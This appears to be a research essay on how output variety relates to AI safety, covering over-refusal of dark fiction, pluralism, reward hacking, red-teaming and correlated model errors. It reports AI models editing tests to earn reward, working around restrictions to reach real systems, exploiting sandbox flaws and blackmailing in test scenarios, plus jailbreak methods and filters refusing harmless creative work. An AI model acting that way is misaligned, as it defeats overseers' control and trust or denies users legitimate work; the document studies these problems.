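A model that avoids writing about conflict can also exclude a point of view. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) examined stories that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote for different countries. In the Israeli stories, war was mostly in the background, and community organising could resolve hostility between neighbours. In the Palestinian stories, the conflict was present but unresolved. The paper suggests the model may be averaging its training texts, or that OpenAI may have trained it to avoid inciting violence. A story can show what war does to people without inciting anyone, so a model that avoids the subject leaves out more than safety requires.

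### When filters block fiction

Filters can block ordinary entertainment too. In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) ran 81 real scripts from popular American television shows through OpenAI's moderation tool. It flagged 69% of them, including half of those rated TV-PG (parental guidance suggested). It flagged only about 18% of the scripts that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote from episode summaries of such shows. The models may have toned down the plots, but the real scripts were probably also longer, which would have given the tool more text to flag. Some flagged ChatGPT responses only carried a warning, so users could still read them.

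Those tests date from 2023, but filters still make mistakes of this kind. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tests AI tools for designing interactive stories. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused four of the benchmark's harmless prompts as "violative cyber content", even on repeated attempts. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. The Fable 5 refusals are weak evidence that dark fiction resembles harmful output, because the filter misclassified a game as a cyberattack.

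One comedian interviewed for *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) said that writers work through offensive or unfair material before they arrive at something acceptable, and that models cut this process short. An offensive draft that nobody would want to publish can still be useful if it leads to an inoffensive joke. A filter that judges each draft separately would block that draft and so prevent the joke.

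A harmless story could also cause harm indirectly, by leading a model to give harmful advice later in the conversation. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) found that after exposure to long, dark narratives, several models made less accurate moral judgments, particularly in ambiguous cases and on questions about vulnerable groups. A developer could reduce this risk without making the story milder by starting requests for advice in a fresh conversation.

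Dark fiction therefore seems to overlap little with harmful output, except where the text itself causes harm, as propaganda can. But these studies mostly measured what models leave out or refuse. None counted how many dark stories contain something that would help a criminal, so this conclusion is based on reasoning about cases like the drug recipe.

### Three kinds of pluralism

For opinions, the overlap depends on how a model is supposed to represent people's disagreements. For example, a parent might ask whether it is acceptable to smack a child, in a country where 20% of adults think it is. The roadmap paper that introduced Overton and distributional pluralism also describes a third kind, *steerable pluralism*.

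| Kind of pluralism | What the parent gets |
|---|---|
| Overton | One answer that sets out all the reasonable views |
| Steerable | An answer from whichever viewpoint the parent names |
| Distributional | Approval in 20% of answers and disapproval in the rest |

People who regard smacking as abuse will consider an answer that approves of it harmful. An Overton answer can report the approving view together with the evidence against it, and a steerable model expresses the view only to users who ask for it. But a model that matches the population has to approve of smacking in one answer out of five. If the judge counts those answers as harmful, the probability of harm can't fall below 20% while the model still matches the population. No training method can change this, because it follows from how matching and harm are defined.

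A developer could remove the approving answers and keep the others in proportion. The model would then misrepresent the population, which would matter to a researcher using it to simulate a survey but much less to the parent. The conflict also applies only to opinions, since a model can match a country's views on war without giving anyone instructions for a weapon.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that many papers measure how much models differ from people, but few try to make a model's output distribution match a distribution of human values.

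### Raters who disagree about harm

The smacking example assumes that a judge has already decided which answers are harmful, but people disagree about that too. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses that an older model without safety filtering had written to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Raters of the same response gave different scores in 85.3% of cases, counting differences as small as one point on a five-point scale.

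The researchers then used the toxicity ratings to train seven models, handling disagreement in five ways.

| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Using every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using only the majority rating. Ali and colleagues conclude that including more people's judgments improves safety, even though their paper's full title refers to trade-offs between safety and inclusivity.

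However, averaging worked almost as well, even though it also reduces several people's judgments to one number. So the gain may come more from recording how toxic people found a response, which a majority vote can discard, than from preserving minority opinions. The models trained only on unanimous ratings also had far fewer examples to learn from.

The study found a trade-off between low toxicity and emotional awareness. Training for both reduced toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.243 when training for low toxicity alone. The study shows that developers can use feedback from a varied group of raters and still reduce average toxicity. But it tested the trained models at temperature 0 and didn't measure output diversity, so it doesn't establish whether they express varied views.

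### When a model can no longer take the other side

A developer might accept a model that favours one view by default, as long as it can take another when users ask. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training*, tested whether models can still do this after one-sided training. They call it *default collapse* when ordinary answers concentrate on one view, and *steerability loss* when instructions to take a different view become less effective.

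Researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism versus collectivism. Each question described an everyday decision and offered two reasonable actions, one for each side. When trained on demonstrations, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions. The preference carried over to subjects left out of the training, such as work and family.

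Further training also made the models worse at following instructions to take the other side. By the end, Llama 3.1 could follow instructions for both sides on almost none of the questions. Refusals explained only a small part of this decline. Usually the model could no longer identify which of the two actions fitted the view the user had requested.

A little extra training on identifying the matching action raised both abilities from near zero to over 90%, and the model largely kept its default view. The instructions for the two tasks were similarly worded, so some of the improvement may come from practice with that wording. Written answers also held up better than multiple-choice answers. Some models that no longer picked the other side's action could still argue for it in their own words, though this ability later declined too.

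All the views in this experiment were reasonable. If the same is true of harmful views, a model trained never to express extremism might become worse at recognising it, which would be a serious fault in a judge. The extra training suggests that developers could address this by teaching the model to identify a view without teaching it to adopt that view.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to control the default. The developer chooses a target share q for each view, and training charges the model for departing from it. If r is a view's share under ordinary reward training, its new share is proportional to

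r^(1 − α) × q^α,

where α runs from 0 (ignore the target) to 1 (match it exactly). Suppose reward training would leave two views at 99% and 1%, for instance by amplifying a majority's preference, and the target is an even split. With α at 0.5, the rarer view rises to about 9%. In preliminary tests, a practical version of the method moved the mix of views closer to its target while training raised the reward for something else.

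In this formula, a developer can exclude a harmful view by setting its target to zero, and can still spread the answers over the other views. But the method doesn't change the relative probabilities of answers that express the same view. If one in a million answers from the rarer view is dangerous, raising that view from 1% to 9% makes those dangerous answers nine times as common. A developer would still need a separate penalty for them.

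### Limits that apply before pluralism

Setting a view's target to zero excludes it before any balancing of views. Anthropic's hard constraints, such as the ban on helping to create biological weapons, are similar limits that apply whatever anyone asks. Other behaviours are defaults that users or businesses can change within the company's policies.

One argument for fixed limits is that the people at risk may have no part in the conversation. A user can agree to hear an offensive joke but can't agree to a weapon's design on behalf of its victims. Anthropic asks its model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message, and reasons that some tasks are too dangerous to help with even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to harm others.

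A limit can also restrict the method of persuasion without excluding any viewpoint. OpenAI's 2025 rules, for example, allow a persuasive speech for either candidate in an election, but not a letter designed to manipulate one demographic group's political views. The ban on praising violent extremism, by contrast, excludes a view for its content.

The objection is that someone has to set these limits, and Ali and colleagues note that small groups of developers often do. They criticise methods that fix principles in advance, because these bypass disagreement and may impose a narrow set of values. Their toxicity data support the objection, because if men and women judge the same responses differently, any threshold for "toxic" will be closer to one group's judgment than the other's. A vote wouldn't remove the problem, since someone would still have to decide who votes and how to word the question.

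The objection is much weaker for weapon instructions, because hardly anyone's moral or political outlook depends on having them. It is therefore strongest against broad limits on offensive or upsetting opinions. A narrow ban on dangerous instructions has almost no overlap with legitimate dissent, but when a model must mirror a population, the overlap is as large as the share of people whose views the judge counts as harmful.

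### Why reinforcement learning needs unusual attempts

Variety has a different use during training. Many reinforcement learning methods compare each attempt's reward with the average for the same task. If all 16 attempts at a programming task are identical, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. If a good approach has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a batch of 16 attempts will include it only 1.6% of the time. More varied attempts give the model a better chance of finding it.

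Exploratory outputs also give a model a better chance of finding a way to cheat. *Reward hacking* means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by editing the tests that a program has to pass. If the scoring software doesn't detect the cheating, training reinforces it just as it would an honest solution.

Reward training can make a rare trick common. At the optimum with a KL penalty of weight 0.1, training has multiplied the probability of an attempt that earns a reward of 1, relative to one that earns 0, by about 22,000. Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 cheats at the start, that cheating and honest success both earn 1, and that failure earns 0.

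| Honest success before training | Cheating after training | Honest success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 69% | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 41% | 41% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 99% |

Cheating becomes far more common in every row, but it dominates only on tasks where honest success is very rare. Developers also most want the model to explore on those tasks.

Reducing the variety of outputs is a poor defence against cheating in training. Even if only 1 in 10,000 attempts involved cheating, a training run with a million attempts would include about 100 that did. Sampling narrow enough to prevent these would also eliminate equally rare honest solutions. If the scoring software recognises cheating and gives it no reward, it removes the incentive however varied the attempts are.

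### Accident or habit

Rule-breaking also occurs outside training and sometimes affects real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that several Anthropic models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most of those cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

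Such actions could be rare accidents of sampling, or they could be what the model usually does in that situation. Less random sampling would prevent many accidents, but it would make usual behavior even more frequent. A tester could distinguish the two by rerunning the model from the same point many times and counting how often it breaks the rule.

An average over all use, such as the rate of under 0.01% that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1, can't settle the question. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic report, gives the same figure for Mythos Preview. Most completions probably involve no restriction that stands in the model's way. If one in 20,000 did, and the model worked around the restriction in half of those cases, the overall rate would be only 0.0025%.

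The October disclosure suggests a habit, because many separate incidents followed the same pattern. A model that has learned to finish tasks may treat a restriction as another obstacle. But a list of incidents leaves out the times the model stopped as it should have, so it can't show how strong the habit is.

Anthropic believes that Claude's blackmail in tests came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company says newer models no longer behave this way. If its explanation is right, the model learned this behaviour from that text, and varied sampling at most affected how often it appeared.

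### Exploring in isolation

Developers can let a model explore freely in a *sandbox*, an environment closed off from real systems. Deleting a database there does no damage if the database is a copy. Developers can then keep the varied attempts that training needs and study the dangerous ones safely.

This works only if the sandbox is closed. In the incidents that Axios reported, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a further safeguard, a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched records of recent internal evaluations. In those that used its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside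 resources. It did find models exploiting mistakes in how staff had configured the sandbox, but no outside system was compromised.

Isolation limits the damage an attempt can do, but it doesn't affect what the model learns. If cheating earns reward, even in a perfectly sealed sandbox, the model will keep the habit after release. The developer therefore also needs a monitor that recognises rule-breaking and withholds the reward.

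How much an imperfect monitor helps depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. In the task with no honest successes, cheating rose from 1 in 10,000 to 69%. If the monitor misses a random 1% of cheating attempts, cheating earns an average reward of only 0.01, and its probability barely changes. If the monitor catches 99% of attempts but always misses one particular trick, that trick keeps its full reward. Its probability rises from one in a million to about 2%, and it accounts for nearly all the remaining cheating.

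No one has yet measured how much useful exploration overlaps with harmful exploration. To do so, researchers would have to collect unusual attempts that earned high rewards and count how many broke a rule. The overlap would surely depend on the task. A model with internet access and a company's passwords has far more ways to do damage than one searching for a mathematical proof.

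## Can variety make harmful outputs rarer?

Varied outputs sometimes include dangerous ones, but variety can also help developers find and remove dangerous outputs. A developer can vary the tests a model faces, the examples it learns from or the answers it gives to users. Evidence that varying one of these reduces harm doesn't show that varying the others would. For example, varied training data doesn't guarantee varied answers, because a model that learned from a million different harmful requests might give all of them the same one-line refusal.

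### Finding failures with varied tests

In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) compared ordinary repeated sampling with a method that selects responses that differ in meaning. They gave four small open models 100 harmful requests from each of four benchmarks. The table shows the average share of requests that got at least one harmful response.

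| Responses per request | Ordinary sampling | Selected for variety |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 45% | 83% |
| 64 | 70% | 96% |
| 1,024 | 97% | – |

A set of 64 varied responses exposed harmful responses to almost as many requests as 1,024 ordinary ones did, and in tests on two of the models it took 8% to 29% of the computing time. Refusals resemble one another, so selecting for variety keeps only a few of them and leaves more room for other responses, including harmful ones. However, the method chooses from a much larger pool than it returns, so some of its advantage comes from extra sampling. It also can't estimate the probability of a harmful response. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, a varied set of 16 may well include it, but a user would still get it only once in 1,000 attempts.

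Changing the prompts can matter even more. On one benchmark, 64 ordinary responses from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, included at least one harmful response for 15% of the requests, and 64 varied responses did so for 43%. When the researchers altered the prompts to weaken refusals, the figures rose to 99% and 100%. Harmful responses became so common that selecting for variety added almost nothing. Repeated sampling was still useful, because a single greedy response to each altered prompt was harmful for only 64% of the requests.

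Language is another source of variety. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, translated 200 harmful English requests into dozens of languages. Olmo 3.1 32B complied with none of the originals but with 13.7% of the translations. Llama 3.3 70B complied with 13.0% of the originals and only 5.3% of the translations, so a developer can't assume that English is the safest language.

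The researchers also replaced general terms in the translations with local groups, events and institutions. With the rest of the wording unchanged, the general and local versions succeeded about equally often, but often on different requests. Of the requests that succeeded in at least one version, only 40% to 45% succeeded in both. A tester who used only one version would have measured about the right failure rate but missed more than a quarter of the failures.

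### Training on the failures

Finding a failure makes a model safer only if the developer can fix it, and preferably similar failures too. Hajra and colleagues trained copies of a model to refuse requests that had earlier drawn harmful responses. Before training, 75% of requests got at least one harmful response in 64 attempts. That fell to 36% after training on failures found by ordinary sampling, and to 24% after training on those found by the varied method. A third method, whose responses differed mostly in wording, lowered the share only to 41%, which suggests that differences in meaning matter more.

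The varied method usually found more failures than ordinary sampling, so the larger number of examples may explain part of its advantage. Hajra and colleagues also don't state whether the requests in the final test were new to the model. The remaining risk was still far from negligible. If every request had the same probability of harm, a fall from 75% to 24% in the chance of at least one harmful response in 64 attempts would mean a fall from about 2.1% to 0.4% per response.

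Other studies did test new prompts, with mixed results. *AutoRed* (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to refuse 2,000 harmful prompts from one automated method. The model became much safer on prompts in a similar style. On one unfamiliar set, the rate of harmful responses fell by 25.2%, and on another it hardly changed.

*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) gives stronger evidence that variety helps. It describes training copies of a small Gemma model, each on attack prompts from a different automated method. The copy trained on prompts from a method designed to seek variety was the most resistant to the other methods' prompts, while the other copies still failed on that method's prompts. Those prompts may also have been more effective individually, which would produce the same pattern.

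Training a model on scenarios very similar to a safety test can make the test overstate how safe the model is. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios in which a Claude model could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar scenarios reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%. But training on near-copies of the test didn't reduce bad behaviour in separate audits.

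Training on a dataset about 1/28 the size of that larger set worked as well on the scenarios and better on an audit. The smaller dataset was much less like the test, because its users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, though. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote them to fit Anthropic's constitution, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues found more direct evidence for variety. They substantially reduced bad behaviour by varying the instructions in other safety training and adding descriptions of software tools, even though the tools were useless for the tasks.

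Developers can also train against several kinds of failure at once. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported on AI agents that devised training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not trained against and in audits of longer conversations. To show that targeting many failures caused these improvements, researchers would need to compare this training with equally intensive training against only one or two.

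### Do broader safety examples work better?

Neuwinger and colleagues also used their method to produce training data. They turned harmful English requests into a large collection in 44 languages, together with harmless requests that have nearly the same wording. They trained several models on demonstrations from this collection mixed with general instructions, then applied preference training. The table compares four assistants before and after both stages.

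| Model | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests | School maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |

All four models became safer, and the gains in languages left out of the training were close to those in the languages included. Both Apertus models refused fewer harmless requests after training, but Olmo refused seven times as many as before. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. All four models also got worse at maths. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest this may be due to the quality of the general instructions rather than the safety examples.

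The main results compare each model with its earlier version, not with a copy trained on an equal number of English examples. They therefore don't show how much of the benefit comes from variety and how much from more safety data. Each model also generated only one greedy response per request, so the results provide little evidence about rare harm.

*TRIDENT* (2025) comes closer to a fair comparison because it trains the same Llama 3.1 8B model on different safety datasets. With a dataset built for variety, the model gave harmful responses to 2% of one benchmark's requests, compared with 3% to 10% for six other datasets and 16% without safety training. On a second benchmark, the rates were 9%, 10% to 19%, and 30% respectively. The varied dataset led to the lowest rate on both benchmarks, but only by one percentage point, and the datasets differ in more than their variety.

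Research on filters suggests that new kinds of training examples help most when they cover something the existing data lacks. For *UniGuard* (2026), researchers removed one type of example at a time from a filter's training data. Removing records of AI agents at work lowered the filter's scores on two benchmarks, from 66.4 to 62.4 and from 64.8 to 60.5. Removing ordinary prompts, responses or conversations made little difference, probably because the remaining data included similar material. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), more varied training data reliably helped filters detect scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, but for some other failures it had no effect or made detection worse.

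Narrow data can sometimes generalise widely too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model to show traits such as honesty and openness to correction in conversations about many subjects. On 44 of 53 evaluations, it did better than a model given the same amount of ordinary training. But when they used only conversations about health, the model still improved on unrelated tests of deception and reward hacking. The traits the examples teach may therefore matter more than the number of subjects they cover.

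### Choosing the best of several answers

Varied answers could make a system safer if it writes several candidates and returns the best one. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) report that such systems become much more likely to return harmful responses when the candidates are more alike.

Whether variety should help depends on how the system chooses. Suppose it writes eight candidates, each with a 10% chance of being harmful.

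| Which candidate the system returns | Chance of harm, independent candidates | Chance of harm, identical candidates |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless one, if there is one | 1 in 100 million | 10% |
| One at random | 10% | 10% |
| A harmful one, if there is one | 57% | 10% |

Variety among answers helps a lot if the selector can detect harm, but it makes things worse if the selector ranks harmful answers above refusals, perhaps because they seem more helpful. Similar answers aren't inherently dangerous, since eight identical refusals are safe.

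The test by Nahin and colleagues pushed responses towards compliance as well as similarity, so harm could have increased even if similarity had no effect. Their closest comparison is with an existing attack method that pushes towards compliance without trying to make the candidates alike. With eight candidates, the existing method succeeded on 36.8% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 46.5% for Nahin and colleagues' method. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 74.9% and 92.6%. With only two candidates, Llama's rates were almost the same, at 35.6% and 35.7%. The two methods also encourage compliance in different ways, so the gaps with eight candidates can't be attributed to similarity alone.

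They also found strong negative correlations between diversity and successful attacks, from −0.61 to −0.84 depending on the model. But compliance alone could produce these correlations, because responses that all begin by agreeing to help will resemble one another. The results are also uncertain because they measured success by checking for stock refusal phrases, so an evasive but harmless reply could count as a successful attack.

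Adding candidates didn't protect the models. When Nahin and colleagues raised the number of candidates from two to 16, their attack's success rate rose from 35.7% to 47.3% for Llama and from 90.5% to 93.6% for Gemma. We would expect this if the selector sometimes preferred harmful answers. With eight candidates, a selector trained with more emphasis on safety reduced the rate for Llama from 46.5% to 27.0%, which also suggests that the choice of selector matters.

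None of these comparisons isolates the effect of similarity. To isolate it, researchers could store a large pool of responses to each request and draw sets of eight from it. Every set would contain the same number of harmful responses, but the responses in some sets would be much more alike than those in others. If the selector returned harmful responses more often from the sets with similar responses, similarity would be responsible.

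Variety can also help detect mistakes, because when a model's answers to the same question contradict each other, at least some are probably wrong. This warning is missing when every sample agrees, as happened on 40% of the questions in one of Liu's tests. On those questions, the model's token probabilities still helped slightly, ranking a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one about 60% of the time. The test concerned false answers rather than dangerous ones.

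### A thousand people with the same bad answer

Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant how much of a medicine to take. In one system, each person gets an independent answer with a 1 in 1,000 chance of recommending a dangerous dose. In another, everyone gets the same answer, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of recommending a dangerous dose.

| | Independent answers | One shared answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of people who get the bad answer | 1 | 1 |
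| Chance that anyone gets it | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance that at least ten people get it | about 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Identical failures are worse than independent ones when the damage grows faster than the number of people affected. If the local hospital has enough antidote for ten patients, it can almost always treat everyone poisoned by independent answers, but not 1,000 people poisoned at once by the same answer. Similarly, if an assistant writes the same security flaw into a thousand companies' programs, an attacker who finds it once can break into all of them.

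On the other hand, identical failures are easier to notice. Suppose one in 20 people who get the bad answer reports it. If each person's answer is generated independently, a single bad answer goes unreported 95% of the time. Even if someone reports it, the developer will almost certainly get a safe answer when asking the question again, so the report may look like a mistake. If everyone gets the same bad answer, the first report will probably arrive after about 20 people have seen it, and the developer can confirm the problem by asking once.

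Early correction can make the shared answer much safer on average. If the developer always corrects a bad answer after 50 people have received it, the average number affected falls from 1 to 0.05. This works only if people ask at different times and the harm appears quickly. The correction comes too late if all 1,000 people take the medicine on the same evening, or if it causes liver damage that appears years later.

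Shared answers also reduce the testing needed. If everyone who asks a question gets the same answer, a tester who asks each question once will find every bad answer. With independent answers, any question that passes the test could still get a bad answer later. Sharing answers helps testers less when users reword their questions.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Spreading users across several companies' models would make failures more independent only if the models fail in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models often fail alike. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More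 accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and designs. Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer would attract people too.

Voting among models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but you can't tell which one from the votes.

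Averaging has the same weakness. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate forecasters reduces the variance of the error by 53% when the correlation is 0.2, but by only 15% when it is 0.77. The figures for people come from earlier research on other questions, so the true difference between models and people could be larger or smaller.

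Comparing one answer from each model can't show whether two models always share a mistake or only occasionally do. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares every answer from one model with every answer from the other. Its score is the number of pairs with the same wrong answer divided by the number with at least one wrong answer. Suppose one model is wrong in three of five attempts and another in two of five, always with the same wrong answer. Of the 25 pairs, six share the wrong answer and 19 have at least one wrong answer, so the score is 6/19, or 32%.

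Correlated judgments can affect people who never chose to use a model. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, in which case careful human recruiters would have rejected them too. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistakes. A safety judge could likewise miss harmful responses from models that share its mistakes.

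Most of these studies measured wrong answers rather than harmful ones, but there is some direct evidence that safety failures overlap too. Nahin and colleagues took prompts that had produced unsafe responses from small open models and tried them on commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, where many also worked. OpenAI's o3-mini was generally the most resistant, but prompts developed on Llama 3.1 8B still produced unsafe responses from it up to 34% of the time. Such shared weaknesses also undermine safeguards that release only outputs several models agree on.
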